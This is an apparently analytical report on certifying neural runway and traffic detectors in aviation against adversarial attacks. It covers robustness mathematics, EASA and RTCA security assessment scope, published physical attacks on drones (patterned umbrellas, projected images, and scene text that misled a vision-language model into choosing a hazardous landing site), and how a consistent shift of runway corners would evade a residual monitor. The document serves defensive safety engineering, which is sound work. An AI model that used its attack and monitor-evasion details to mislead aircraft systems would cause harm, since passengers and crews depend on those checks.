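These are the same numbers as in the scale for failure conditions, but here they apply to each noisy image rather than each flight hour. Making the target a million times stricter less than doubles the distance to the boundary. Larger images make the comparison worse. For a 512 by 512 tile, the size Daedalean's traffic detector uses, the last figure in the table falls to about 0.7%.

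Suppose s is two steps on the 256-level scale of pixel values. Random noise then changes about four in five values by at least one step. If every value matters equally to the network, an attacker could cross the boundary by changing about 4,700 values, 3% of the total, by one step each.

As in the weighted-sum example, very little of the random noise pushes in the harmful direction. A safety target under random noise limits only how often the noise pushes far enough in that direction to cause an error. A system can meet that target even if a very small alteration aimed in the same direction would cross the decision boundary, so meeting the target does not ensure worst-case robustness.

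### How well the flat boundary describes real networks

A real network's boundary is not flat. Ford and colleagues, who used the same formula, tested how much this matters on two standard photo collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. By the formula, the nearest error should be at a distance of about 2.3 times that level. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the image in the most harmful direction while keeping the total change within a limit. For most images, the distance they found was close to the flat-boundary prediction. The prediction was furthest off for a network trained on attack images, where the errors found were further away than predicted.

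In one example, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The noise had a typical length of 31.4 in the paper's units. The flat-boundary formula put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, less than a thousandth of the length of the noise. For this image, then, the formula overstated the network's worst-case robustness.

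They also drew on a theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image are errors, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within a distance of

**−s·Φ⁻¹(μ)**

of an error, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. At one in a billion this is again 6s. A flat boundary gives the greatest median distance possible, so no clever network design can keep that error rate and push errors further from the typical noisy image.

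The theorem concerns noisy copies of an image, not the clean image itself. This distinction matters because a network trained on attack images of handwritten digits resisted small alterations of the test images but performed no better in noise. A worst-case test on clean images alone could therefore miss poor performance under ordinary noise.

Later work qualifies the link. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied a controlled visual classification problem and approximated training on unlimited data. Ordinary errors clustered near the true dividing line between classes, on images that people also find harder. Adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. But when the researchers searched only the "manifold", roughly the images that the task could produce, adversarial errors fell by 90%. Training with Gaussian noise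 had a similar effect, which fits the earlier finding that robustness to noise and to attack improve together. The remaining errors lay near the true dividing line and looked like ordinary hard cases. If the same holds for runway images, most adversarial failures involve images that an aircraft camera would never record unless someone tampered with them. That isn't a safe assumption, because real training data are limited and real scenes are far more varied.

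### Whether safety needs this much

These results also give critics of a worst-case requirement their best objection. Safety targets limit how often something goes wrong, and an input that never occurs does not count towards them. Pai defines a model's probability of failure as

**P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x)·P(x)**

where the sum runs over all inputs, 1_f(x) is 1 if the model's answer for x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and P(x) is how often x occurs. An adversarial example that would take longer than the age of the universe to arise by chance adds practically nothing to this sum.

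Pai's example is a braking system that looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, using twelve successive images to decide whether a sign is present. Failing to warn the crew is a Minor condition, and after the analysis has divided up the allowed failure probability, the learned component is allowed to fail to confirm a sign on about 2 flights in 10,000. If six detections out of twelve are enough to confirm a sign and misses are independent, a network that misses one image in ten would fail to confirm about one sign in 20,000, well within the target. A safety engineer could therefore accept that network even though it often fails on single images.

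A worst-case requirement can demand far more. Suppose the system must withstand changes of up to s in every pixel value, where s is the standard deviation of the noise, and every value matters equally. The flat decision boundary would then have to be at least 388s away. At that distance, the error rate under random noise is about 10⁻³²⁶⁹⁰, whereas the strictest target in aviation is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

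Defenders of the requirement can reply that the sum depends on P(x), which nobody knows for all the images a camera will record. The noise calculation also assumes that each pixel value varies independently, but many real disturbances, such as glare and compression artefacts, follow patterns. The same pattern can recur from frame to frame, so misses may not be independent either. Random noise typically has about 0.26% of its length pointing toward the decision boundary. A patterned disturbance of the same length needs only six times that share to cause an error, which can happen by chance.

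Ford and colleagues found that a network trained to tolerate noise was 57% accurate on severely noisy photographs but only 10% accurate on versions of the same photographs that had also gone through JPEG compression, although people could hardly see the difference. No attacker was involved, and testing only with random noise would have missed the problem. An ordinary test with compressed images would have caught it, so the case supports a wider range of tests at least as strongly as it supports a worst-case requirement. The requirement has the advantage only for disturbances that no one thought to test and that fall within its bound.

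The isoperimetric inequality provides a stronger reply, because it also shows that robustness limits the error rate under noise. If at least half of the noisy copies of an image have no error within 6s, then the error rate under that noise cannot exceed one in a billion. An engineer could draw twenty noisy copies at random and prove for each that no alteration of length up to 6s causes an error. If fewer than half of all copies had this property, the chance of all twenty passing would be less than one in a million. Random testing would need about three billion noisy copies without a failure to support the same error rate, and with only 95% confidence. Proving worst-case robustness would then help demonstrate that a system meets an ordinary safety target, which is hardly feasible through random testing.

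This works for one starting image and one kind of noise, and it depends on proofs that may be infeasible for large networks. It also justifies only a small bound. An alteration of length 6s corresponds to a failure rate that aviation already uses, but letting every pixel value move by s allows alterations 65 times as long. An applicant held to the larger bound could fairly ask what, other than a deliberate attacker, would produce such alterations.

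## The case for handling attacks through the security risk assessment

If only a deliberate attacker would produce the larger alterations, an applicant could ask to address them in the security risk assessment, where aviation already deals with electronic attacks on aircraft systems. That assessment may produce a robustness figure, but only if the threats warrant one, so two aircraft with the same detector could have different figures.

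The Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) presents an industry version of this view. The subcommittee behind it, led by engineers from GE Aerospace and Boeing, complained that the bodies writing certification standards for machine learning were guarding only against unintentional errors. It asked SAE and EUROCAE to include security guidance in the first issue of their joint standard. It also wanted protection to be proportionate to risk. Aviation already grades security work by assurance level, with SAL 3 for the more severe threats, and the subcommittee wanted similar levels for the aspects unique to machine learning.

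This is weaker support for handling camera attacks through the security risk assessment than it first appears. The Aerospace Industries Association names four threats: poisoning, bias introduction, model extraction for reverse engineering, and "model bypassing", in which an attacker arranges conditions so that the system never invokes the model. None of these is an altered scene in front of a camera. The association also considers the existing security standards insufficient to fully protect an aircraft with learned components.

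In *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), a European Defence Agency working group lists evasion attacks in a risk assessment guideline, alongside wrong test data and hardware failures. The group considers that no single defence covers every attack and that defences can lower a model's overall performance. If protection can make a model perform worse, that is a reason to require only as much as the threat justifies.

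EASA took a similar position on aircraft security generally, before learned components were at issue. When it consulted on its security rules, an engineer from the consultancy Atkins proposed that all air systems should be "cyber resilient". EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2019-01* (2020) records that the agency declined because some systems may need to be fail-safe or resilient, depending on impact and likelihood, and the risk assessment determines which.

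### Chance failures and deliberate ones

According to RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018), a standard from the US counterpart of EUROCAE, existing safety processes have not had to consider intentional disruption. A calculation with invented figures shows what they can miss. Suppose that a runway detector goes badly wrong on a certain set of images, and that an aircraft meets one of them by chance once in ten billion approaches. Suppose also that somebody tries to create such an image deliberately once in a million approaches, and succeeds one time in ten. Then the two rates are

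**by chance: 1 in 10,000,000,000 approaches**

**by intent: 1/1,000,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 10,000,000 approaches**

A failure is a thousand times more likely to come from a deliberate attack than from chance. If one approach counts as one flight hour, for simplicity, the chance rate is a tenth of the limit for catastrophic failures, and the deliberate rate is a hundred times the limit. Making chance failures ten times rarer would lower the total rate by less than 0.1%, while reducing the attacker's success rate to one in a hundred would lower it almost tenfold.

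Putting the "one in a million" figure into a certification argument would be a mistake, though, because attempts don't occur at a steady rate. If a pattern lies beside a busy runway for a day and forty aircraft with the same detector land there, one attempt affects forty approaches. The detectors would also tend to fail together, since copies of the same network respond alike. The number of attempts also depends partly on how well the first ones work, because success encourages repetition.

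Past experience doesn't supply the missing number either, because it stops being a guide to future attacks once somebody publishes a working pattern. Thirty million approaches without an attack would ordinarily support an attack rate below one in ten million approaches with 95% confidence, but that inference assumes that the rate stays the same.

In the same consultation, Rolls-Royce asked EASA what units an applicant should use to measure security risk, what number marked the threshold, and whether engineers should somehow convert the risk into hazardous events per engine flying hour and keep the one-in-a-billion limit. EASA referred Rolls-Royce to a table in the industry guidance and gave no number of its own.

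The calculation is an argument against relying on failure probabilities, but not against worst-case robustness, which would also reduce the attacker's one-in-ten chance of success. The security assessment can reduce the number of attempts as well, for example through measures that make the attack harder to prepare. It also gives the applicant a reason to stop adding protection at some point.

### One scenario taken through the process

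Security became part of EASA's certification specifications in July 2020. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) describes an accepted way to comply, though applicants may propose another. In it, EASA recognises equivalent pairs of industry documents from EUROCAE and RTCA. ED-202A, paired with DO-326A, sets out the activities the applicant should carry out, and ED-203A, paired with DO-356A, gives methods for carrying them out.

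Suppose the crew of a large aeroplane use a display driven by a learned runway detector, much like the one in EASA's landing guidance example. An attacker alters the ground markings near the runway threshold so that the detector places the runway too far to one side. The dimensions and ratings that follow are invented.

The applicant first sets the scope of the assessment by drawing a perimeter around the system. The perimeter includes the camera, the computer that runs the network and the display, but not the airport fence or the staff who inspect the runway. Under EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2014), the applicant's security work doesn't directly address the policies and procedures of external systems, but the applicant documents its assumptions about them. For example, the applicant might assume that airport staff check the area around the threshold before the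 first landing of each day. Any credit the applicant took for that check is invalid at an airfield where nobody does it.

The applicant then identifies what is worth attacking and the threat conditions that could follow. A threat condition is the security equivalent of a failure condition, an effect on the aircraft that somebody could cause deliberately. An aeroplane whose outer wheels are 9 metres apart has 18 metres to spare on either side when it is centred on a runway 45 metres wide. The threat condition could therefore be that the display guides the aircraft at least 18 metres, or 40% of the runway's width, to one side without a warning. The runway and the offset grow together in the camera image as the aircraft approaches, so the attack has to keep the estimate wrong by at least 40% of the runway's apparent width until it is too late for the crew to correct. EASA's upper estimate for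 a display of this kind was Hazardous. The applicant might argue for a lower rating because the crew can see the real runway in clear weather, but suppose it accepts Hazardous.

A threat scenario describes how an attacker could bring about the threat condition. The same condition usually needs several scenarios because attackers could cause it in different ways, such as corrupting image data through a maintenance laptop or altering markings on the ground. For the altered markings, the applicant could break the attack into steps and look for a protection at each one.

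| What the attacker has to achieve | Possible protection | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the network, or one that behaves like it | Encrypt the stored parameters and limit who can see them | Review and penetration testing |
| Alter the ground unnoticed | Fences, patrols and runway inspections | Record as an assumption about the airport |
| Keep the estimate displaced from frame to frame | Train the network to resist patterns up to a stated size | Attack the converted network that will fly |
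| Get the false position onto the display | Compare it with another source of position | Feed in displaced estimates and see whether the monitor rejects them |
| Have the crew follow the display | Require a look at the runway by a set height | Simulator trials with crews |

The first protection may be weaker than it seems. According to *LARD 2.0*, several groups have already used a public set of runway images to develop or test detectors. An attacker could train a substitute network on those images and design a pattern that fools it, and the same pattern might also fool the real network.

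The applicant can also build protection into the detector's design. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes a network that steers a simulated Cessna along a runway using images reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. The researchers thought such a small input might make the network more robust to changes in pixel values. In the weighted-sum calculation above, 128 inputs give an attacker an advantage of about 11 over random noise, compared with about 890 for a full colour tile. But a landing system has to find a distant runway, which may not be visible in such a coarse image.

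Once the scenario is clear, the applicant rates the risk. EASA treats risk as a combination of severity and the "potentiality to attack" or, inversely, the difficulty of attacking. Engineers would consider the skill, equipment, time, knowledge and access an attacker needs. Suppose they judge the likelihood to be medium on a scale of low, medium and high.

EASA's threshold for acceptable risk varies with the type of aircraft. In its example, a threat condition with a Major effect may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane, depending on the level of threat, while the same safety risk may be acceptable on a large rotorcraft. Since the effect here is Hazardous, the applicant would probably have to add protection and then rate the scenario again. Most of the protections in the table make the attack harder. The monitor also normally makes the effect less severe, because the crew lose the guidance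 instead of receiving false guidance. The applicant repeats the cycle until every remaining risk is acceptable.

Finally, the applicant verifies that the protections work. EASA expects a combination of analysis, security-oriented robustness testing, inspections and reviews, and, when necessary, testing from the perspective of a potential adversary. For the altered markings, the applicant could give a test team full access to the detector and ask the team to try to displace the guidance by 18 metres while the monitor is running. This is a harder test than a fixed set of attack images because the team can adapt to the defence.

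The aim is a system with either no identifiable vulnerabilities or none that an attacker could exploit to cause an unacceptable effect. Few learned detectors could meet the first condition, so the applicant would normally rely on the second. The assessment might still produce something close to a worst-case requirement, for example that no panel below a certain size may displace the guidance by 18 metres. The size would be based on what a person could plausibly put down between inspections, and an applicant with a dependable monitor might not need the requirement.

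### Whether a printed pattern falls within the process

AMC 20-42 covers only intentional unauthorised electronic interaction, or IUEI. RTCA defines this as any event or circumstance "with the potential to affect the aircraft due to human action" involving unauthorised access to information or aircraft system interfaces, or their unauthorised use, disclosure, denial, disruption, modification or destruction. The definition includes malware, forged data and the effects of external systems, but "does not include physical attacks or electromagnetic disturbance". For physical attacks, RTCA refers readers to aviation security documents such as Annex 17 of the international civil aviation convention.

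EUROCAE's 2014 text also excludes physical attacks, and so does the FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), a proposed US rule. Physical attacks are therefore clearly excluded, but the definitions leave open whether a printed pattern that misleads a camera is one.

On a narrow reading, the security risk assessment does not cover a printed pattern placed on the ground, because the attacker never touches the aircraft's electronics. EUROCAE's definition concerns "electronic information or electronic aircraft system interfaces", and a printed sheet is neither. EASA described the threats behind its 2020 rules as unauthorised interaction with the aircraft's on-board electronic networks and systems. The FAA also cites a glossary entry that excludes "physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming". Jamming only sends radiation towards an antenna, so if it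 counts as a physical attack, light from a pattern entering a lens could count as one too.

On the broad reading, the pattern is forged data. It damages nothing and works only because of how the software interprets it. RTCA's 2018 definition dropped the word "electronic" before "information" and "interfaces", and a camera that supplies guidance is plausibly an interface. The FAA's examples of excluded physical threats are improper maintenance, fuel contamination and cut wires, all of which involve access to the aircraft itself. The main text of the FAA's proposal refers to "physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming", which makes jamming a separate exclusion, so it no longer supports the narrow reading. The FAA also lists satellite navigation data among the sources of vulnerability. Showing a camera a false runway edge resembles sending a false navigation signal, whereas dazzling it resembles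 jamming.

The broad reading better fits the purpose of the rules, which is to prevent false or corrupted information from making aircraft systems behave dangerously. But the narrow reading is defensible, and an applicant could use it to limit the assessment to pixel changes made inside the aircraft's electronics, leaving out altered ground markings, which require no electronic access. EASA's mention of evasion in IS-01 points towards the broad reading but does not change the definition. To ensure that the security assessment covers visual attacks, the authorities would therefore need to say so in writing.

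### Which aircraft and organisations it reaches

Even on the broad reading, the assessment isn't mandatory for every aircraft. In its 2020 responses, EASA stated that security considerations would not be mandatory for small aeroplanes at certification levels 1 to 3, which have up to nine passenger seats, or for the lightest categories. The first aircraft to carry learned landing guidance may be among these, since EASA's own example of such a system is for small aircraft. EASA could still require the assessment for a particular project through a special condition.

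Small aeroplane manufacturers can use ASTM's *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions*, which covers certification levels 1 to 4. Applicants who use it must address threat conditions that can cause Hazardous or Catastrophic failure conditions. Its scope is also IUEI, so the dispute over printed patterns applies to it.

In the United States, the FAA has handled aircraft security through special conditions since the Boeing 787 and issued 68 of them from 2013 to 2022. Its proposed rule would require manufacturers of large aeroplanes to identify and assess security risks and mitigate them as necessary. The FAA considers its existing rules sufficient for small aeroplanes and rotorcraft. Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported on 1 June that the FAA had not yet sent the final rule for White House review. A separate proposal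 would require drone manufacturers to protect against intentional unauthorized electronic interaction (IUEI), according to *Hacker No Fly Zone*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

The EU's Part-IS rules also require organisations to manage information security risks that could affect aviation safety. Regulation 2022/1645 applies to design and production organisations and airports, and Regulation 2023/203 to operators, maintenance organisations and training organisations, among others. An important tool is an information security management system, which EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.AR Issue 1, Amendment 1* (2025) describes as a systematic way to establish, monitor and continually improve an organisation's security. EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.I.OR* (2023) includes guidance on risk assessment, risk treatment and internal reporting.

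For a runway detector, Part-IS would help most before the aircraft flies. A developer that controls access to its training images and trained network makes it harder for an attacker to poison the data or practise on an exact copy of the network. An operator's reporting scheme could also reveal a series of odd guidance errors at one airport. But Part-IS doesn't make the detector harder to fool, and an airport's information security duties may not extend to a panel on the grass.

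### What published attacks support

The likelihood rating in the worked scenario needs evidence, but published attacks on runway or intruder detectors are scarce. *LARD 2.0* mentions one adversarial study among the research that builds on the LARD runway images. That study, *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024), lists adversarial attacks as one of three significant challenges for learned runway detection. It tests resilience on images from the dataset, so it can't show whether a pattern on the ground would keep fooling the detector throughout an approach.

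The strongest results come from related tasks on drones. Ebine, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) attacked ORB-SLAM3, software that works out a drone's position from what its camera sees. They projected moving images into the camera's view, which distorted the software's estimate of the drone's motion. Across simulations and experiments with real cameras, the largest position error was 252 metres. However, a projected video is harder to hide near a runway than a printed panel. ORB-SLAM3 matches image features with conventional algorithms and doesn't need a neural network, so a robustness requirement on learned models would not cover this attack, but a security assessment of camera-based positioning could.

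The highest success rate was for an attack on the choice of landing site. The Decoder reported that Burbano and colleagues misled a drone's vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, by placing written messages in the scene. The attack succeeded 92% of the time in a closed-loop simulation, where the drone's movements affect what it sees next. In one case, the model chose a hazardous area because a sign there labeled it safe. This shows that an object in the scene can control a landing decision, but the 92% rate is weak evidence of how vulnerable a runway detector would be, because a runway detector locates corners and does not interpret text.

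Tests on commercial products give the best evidence that such attacks work outside a simulator. DroneXL (2026) described FlyTrap, an attack that researchers at the University of California, Irvine, developed against drones that follow a person by camera, including the DJI Mini 4 Pro. A patterned umbrella makes the drone's software act as if the person were walking away, so the drone moves closer until the attacker can catch it with a net or make it crash. The attack uses no jamming or hacked firmware. An aircraft traffic detector that judges distance partly from an object's size in the image might have a similar weakness, although an attacker would have to fool it at a far greater range.

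Other work suggests that an attacker can overcome the changing view. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes earlier experiments, in simulation and the real world, that accounted for image sequences and different viewing angles. In them, patches at fixed positions badly corrupted a navigation system's estimate of distance travelled. The paper's own attack is designed to give the attacker full control over a drone, but it assumes the attacker knows the network's parameters.

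Ordinary marks on a runway may have little effect on a vision system. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports tests of a Boeing network that uses a wing camera to estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The researchers added a tyre mark to the simulated runway and varied its position and appearance, but it had so little effect that they dropped it from the study. Because nobody had designed the mark to fool the network, the result suggests that random vandalism is a minor threat and that an attacker would need specialist skill.

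Together, these studies support a medium rating for altered markings near a runway. A low rating would be hard to defend because physical patterns already work on drones in flight. A high rating would need stronger evidence, such as a printed pattern that shifts an aircraft's guidance on a real approach, preferably made without access to the network's parameters. The evidence for traffic detection is even weaker, so a medium rating there would be a cautious assumption.

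### Judgement and ageing

Another team could look at the same studies and choose a low rating. ASTM (2023) explicitly defines an assessment as "an evaluation based upon engineering judgment". An applicant with a schedule to keep has an incentive to rate the attack as difficult, and the authority can't check that rating against past attacks because hardly any are on record.

Somebody would still have to use judgement to choose a fixed robustness figure, but they would do so once, in public and for all applicants, which is an advantage. The authority can get some of the same consistency from security assessments by publishing the scenarios that every applicant has to consider. The ratings can also be based on what attackers are able to do rather than on guesses about their motives, as Universal Alloy Corporation, a design organisation, urged EASA in the 2020 consultation. Capability is easier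 to test than motive, because the applicant can hire people to attempt the attack.

The more serious problem is that a rating can become outdated. It may depend on the attacker needing rare expertise, and a published tool can remove that need within weeks, while an aircraft stays in service for decades. In the same consultation, pilots and airlines asked for protections that are as future-proof as possible, and for timely updates when a technology such as encryption becomes insecure. EASA noted the comments without changing its text, but AMC 20-42 does require follow-up. The applicant should assess the impact of threats that earlier assessments did not foresee and, if a threat is unacceptable, tell the operators and the authority that it needs to be mitigated and how to do so.

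Weak encryption is simpler to fix than a detector that attackers can easily fool, because engineers can usually replace it with a stronger method that already exists. The detector has no equally dependable replacement. Retraining also changes the network's behaviour on ordinary images, so the applicant would have to repeat much of the learning assurance work, and the next attack might fool the new network too. A mathematical proof that the network withstands every alteration within a bound would hold whatever tools attackers acquired, and would become outdated only if they found alterations outside the bound.

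When a display assists a pilot in clear weather, the operator can simply stop using it in the meantime and have the pilot land by eye. But if the same detector steers an aircraft with no pilot aboard, switching it off may leave no other way to land, so a rating that can change suddenly is a much weaker basis for approval.

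## The case for leaving visual attacks outside equipment certification

A regulator could also decide that airports, police and flight crews, rather than the company that builds the detector, should deal with people who tamper with what an aircraft's camera sees. The applicant would still have to show that the detector works in glare, rain and camera noise, but would not have to consider altered ground markings in either learning assurance or the security risk assessment.

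In print, this view appears mainly as a limit on scope, usually with no reason given. RTCA, EUROCAE and the FAA all exclude physical attacks from aircraft security work, although their definitions leave unclear whether a printed pattern is one. The Aerospace Industries Association objected when it found that the groups drafting machine learning standards were also leaving out deliberate attacks. The six concerns that Bezzecchi and colleagues say the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard has to address include training data, unintended behaviour and explainability, but not deliberate attack. They also list six properties that the FAA expects applicants to measure. The most relevant is "sensitivity", the change in a model's output when its input changes, but the FAA's description does not mention changes chosen to do harm.

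In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) propose a scoring scheme for certification and try it on a system that identifies military and civilian vehicles from a surveillance aircraft. The system scores 92 out of 100 on robustness tests that cover partly hidden vehicles, motion blur and noise, "without adversarial scenarios". They give no reason for the exclusion. It is odd because anyone operating a military vehicle has an obvious motive to mislead the detector. The most likely justification is that the system is at assurance level D, so a failure would have only minor effects on the aircraft carrying it.

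The strongest form of the view has to be assembled from several authors, none of whom concludes that certification should ignore visual attacks.

| Part of the argument | Closest published support |
|---|---|
| Others are responsible for physical attacks | Scope definitions from RTCA, EUROCAE and the FAA |
| Effort should go to the greater threats | The Aerospace Industries Association's principle of proportionality |
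| Defences can make a model worse | The European Defence Agency working group; Ford and colleagues |
| Something else will catch a wrong estimate | Cima and colleagues on trackers; EASA on monitors |

### Who guards the runway

RTCA leaves physical attacks to Annex 17, which covers protecting civil aviation against unlawful interference. There are good practical reasons for this division. A fence or a patrol protects every aircraft that lands, including those with old detectors that a new certification requirement would not cover. Airport staff can remove a suspicious panel in minutes, while a manufacturer may need months to retrain a network and get it reapproved. Pilots already trust runway markings without carrying equipment to authenticate them.

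But the airport controls only part of what the camera sees. In the runway images used in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, the runway often fills a small fraction of a picture of about 3,000 by 2,000 pixels. The network that locates the runway's corners receives a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, under 1% of the picture. Much of the rest may be fields, roads and roofs outside the airport fence. Cropping keeps most of this away from that network, but the stage that first finds the runway has to search the whole picture. Many small airfields also have no fence or permanent staff, and small aircraft may be the first to carry these systems. In an attack on traffic detection, the pattern would be on another aircraft or a drone, possibly far from any airport.

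Airport staff also need to know what to look for. A pattern that fools a network may look like a tarpaulin or worn paint, and an inspector has no reason to remove it without a warning from the manufacturer. In a security risk assessment, the applicant would record as an assumption that it relies on inspections, which gives somebody a reason to pass that warning on. If certification left out visual attacks entirely, airports would be responsible for finding these patterns without being told what they look like.

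### Simpler ways to endanger an aircraft

Someone who wants to disrupt a landing could shine a laser at the crew, fly a drone into the approach path or leave a vehicle on the runway, all without any knowledge of neural networks. If a requirement blocks only the most difficult method, an attacker can switch to an easier one, and the applicant has spent its money without making anyone safer. The documents that exclude visual attacks do not give this reason, but it fits the Aerospace Industries Association's view that the most effort should go to the greatest concerns. The association adds that proportionate measures help prevent complacency among the people who carry them out.

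The argument also applies to attacks on the camera. An attacker could mark out a convincing false runway edge instead of searching for a subtle pattern. Even a perfectly robust detector would report the false edge, because it is in the picture, and no requirement to withstand small alterations would cover this attack.

Attackers have simpler ways to disrupt a landing, but crews notice most of them. A crew can see a vehicle on the runway and abandon the landing, whereas a pattern that misleads the vision system leaves the guidance display looking normal. Safety analysis also adds up the causes of a failure condition, so engineers leave out a cause of false guidance only if it is rare enough to neglect, not because another cause is more common. Easier attacks are therefore a reason to give robustness a lower priority, but the applicant would still need some estimate of the remaining risk before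 ignoring it.

### What robust training costs

A network trained on attack images may have to give up cues that help on ordinary images but that an attacker could easily change. Some of that loss is unavoidable. Suppose a distant runway is 6 steps brighter than the grass on the 256-level scale of pixel values, and the bound lets an attacker change each value by up to 4 steps. Darkening the runway by 4 and brightening the grass by 4 leaves the grass 2 steps brighter. A network that withstands every such change can't rely on the original difference in brightness. In general, a bound of ε steps lets an attacker erase any contrast of up to 2ε. Fog reduces contrast, so a bound that is harmless on a clear day could prevent the network from using the runway's edges in haze. This fits Ford and colleagues' finding that training on attack images made photograph classifiers much worse at low contrast.

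Results from runway images are more encouraging but do not isolate the downside of adversarial training. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* reports the average error over six outputs, such as distance along the approach, pitch and roll. The researchers trained their detector on pairs of ordinary and attacked images.

| Detector and test images | Error on simulated images | Error on real images |
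|---|---|---|
| Trained on attacks, ordinary images | 19.5% | 26.3% |
| Trained on attacks, attacked images | 21.4% | 29.0% |
| Best rival, ordinary images | 22.8% | 31.9% |

The detector trained on attacks was more accurate on ordinary images than any rival, so these results do not support the claim that robust training must harm normal performance. But the rivals were different models, and some or all of the new detector's lead may come from its large vision network, which the researchers had first trained on road images. To measure how robust training affects normal performance, they would have to compare the same network trained with and without the attack images. The real test set also had only 103 images, and the researchers used the same attack algorithms in training and testing. An increase of about two or three percentage points under familiar attacks does not show how accurate the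 detector would be under the worst alteration within a bound.

Even a known loss of accuracy would not settle the matter, because it has to be set against the attacks prevented. Let a be the rate of attempted attacks per approach, and suppose that robust training lowers the attacker's chance of success from q₀ to q₁ but adds Δ to the rate of dangerous ordinary failures. If both kinds of failure are equally harmful, robust training improves safety when

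**a × (q₀ − q₁) > Δ**

The security calculation used invented figures of one attempted attack per million approaches and a success rate that robust training cuts from one in ten to one in a hundred. With those figures, the training would prevent 9 successful attacks per 100 million approaches. Ordinary dangerous failures in that example occurred once in ten billion approaches, so they could become several hundred times more common before the training did net harm. If attacks were attempted only once in a billion approaches, the training would do net harm even before ordinary failures doubled. The objection is therefore strong only where attacks are very rare. A monitor also changes the comparison, because when it catches an ordinary error, the crew lose their guidance but are not misled.

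### Comparing the estimate with another source

The most important argument for the exclusion is that the network would not need to withstand attacks if another part of the aircraft reliably caught its wrong estimates. This argument depends on what the estimates are compared with.

| Comparison | What it can catch | What can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | A displacement larger than the combined error of the two sources | Small displacements, or larger ones if the satellite position is also false |
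| Inertial data (measured acceleration and rotation) | Sudden jumps in position | Displacements that grow slowly, because inertial position drifts |
| Runway database (surveyed corner positions) | Corners that do not fit the runway's known shape | Corners that all move as if the aircraft were somewhere else |

The satellite comparison shows the basic compromise. Suppose the camera's sideways position has a typical error (standard deviation) of 2 metres and the satellite position has a typical error of 3 metres. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two positions has a standard deviation of √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6 metres. The designer chooses how many standard deviations the difference must reach to trigger an alarm. The table assumes one comparison a second over a two-minute approach, with Gaussian errors that are independent from one second to the next.

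| Alarm limit | Difference that triggers an alarm | Approaches with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 10.8 m | 28% |
| 4 standard deviations | 14.4 m | 0.8% |
| 5 standard deviations | 18.0 m | 0.007% |

In the earlier example of altered runway markings, the dangerous displacement was 18 metres. The strictest limit in the table would catch it early but would also interrupt more than a quarter of normal approaches. At the loosest limit, any one comparison would trigger an alarm for that displacement only about half the time. An attack that lasts for many seconds gives the monitor more chances to detect it, and averaging several comparisons would reduce the random error. But satellite errors change slowly, so the gain is smaller than it looks.

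The comparison may also be missing when the camera matters most. In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) describe vision as a complement to satellite navigation, particularly where satellite signals are unavailable or degraded. A system certified for use without satellite navigation can't rely on it to expose a visual attack.

### Checking the runway's shape

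A check against the runway database needs no satellite signal during the approach. The version in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* works like this:

1. The network estimates where each runway corner lies in the image and how uncertain each estimate is.
2. Software finds the aircraft pose that best fits those estimates, given the surveyed positions of the corners.
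3. Software calculates where the corners would appear from that pose.
4. Software measures the remaining mismatches, scales them by the stated uncertainties, and adds up their squares to give a score R.
5. The system rejects the estimate if R is above a limit T.

Four corners provide eight image coordinates, and a pose consists of six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. That leaves two spare measurements for the check. If the errors are Gaussian and the network states their size correctly, the chance of rejecting a good estimate is

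**P(R > T) = e^(−T/2)**

so a false alarm rate of one in a thousand requires a limit of about 13.8.

In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No possible aircraft pose fitted both the misplaced far end and the correct near corners, so the mismatch was large and the check rejected the estimate. The researchers did not test a deliberate attack, but they added the same error to the network's predictions for their validation images, and the resulting scores were clearly separate from the ordinary ones.

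A deliberate attack could exploit the six directions in which the check can't detect errors. If an attacker moves all four corners to where they would appear from 18 metres to one side, the corners still form a plausible runway and R does not rise. The researchers acknowledge that the check weakens as errors at different corners become more correlated, and that it can't detect a fault when the errors are perfectly correlated. Adding reference points doesn't remove this weakness. Twenty points would give 40 coordinates and 34 spare measurements, but a false pose would still fit all of them. If inertial sensors supply the orientation, only three unknowns remain, but sideways position is still one of them.

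Accidental errors rarely line up this way, but an attacker who can alter individual pixels can choose these corner positions as the target. An attack with a printed pattern is harder, because the pattern would have to shift all four corners consistently as the aircraft approaches. The network also supplies the uncertainties used in step 4, so an attack that inflated them would reduce R and make a wrong estimate easier to accept.

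### An error bound that depends on the attacker

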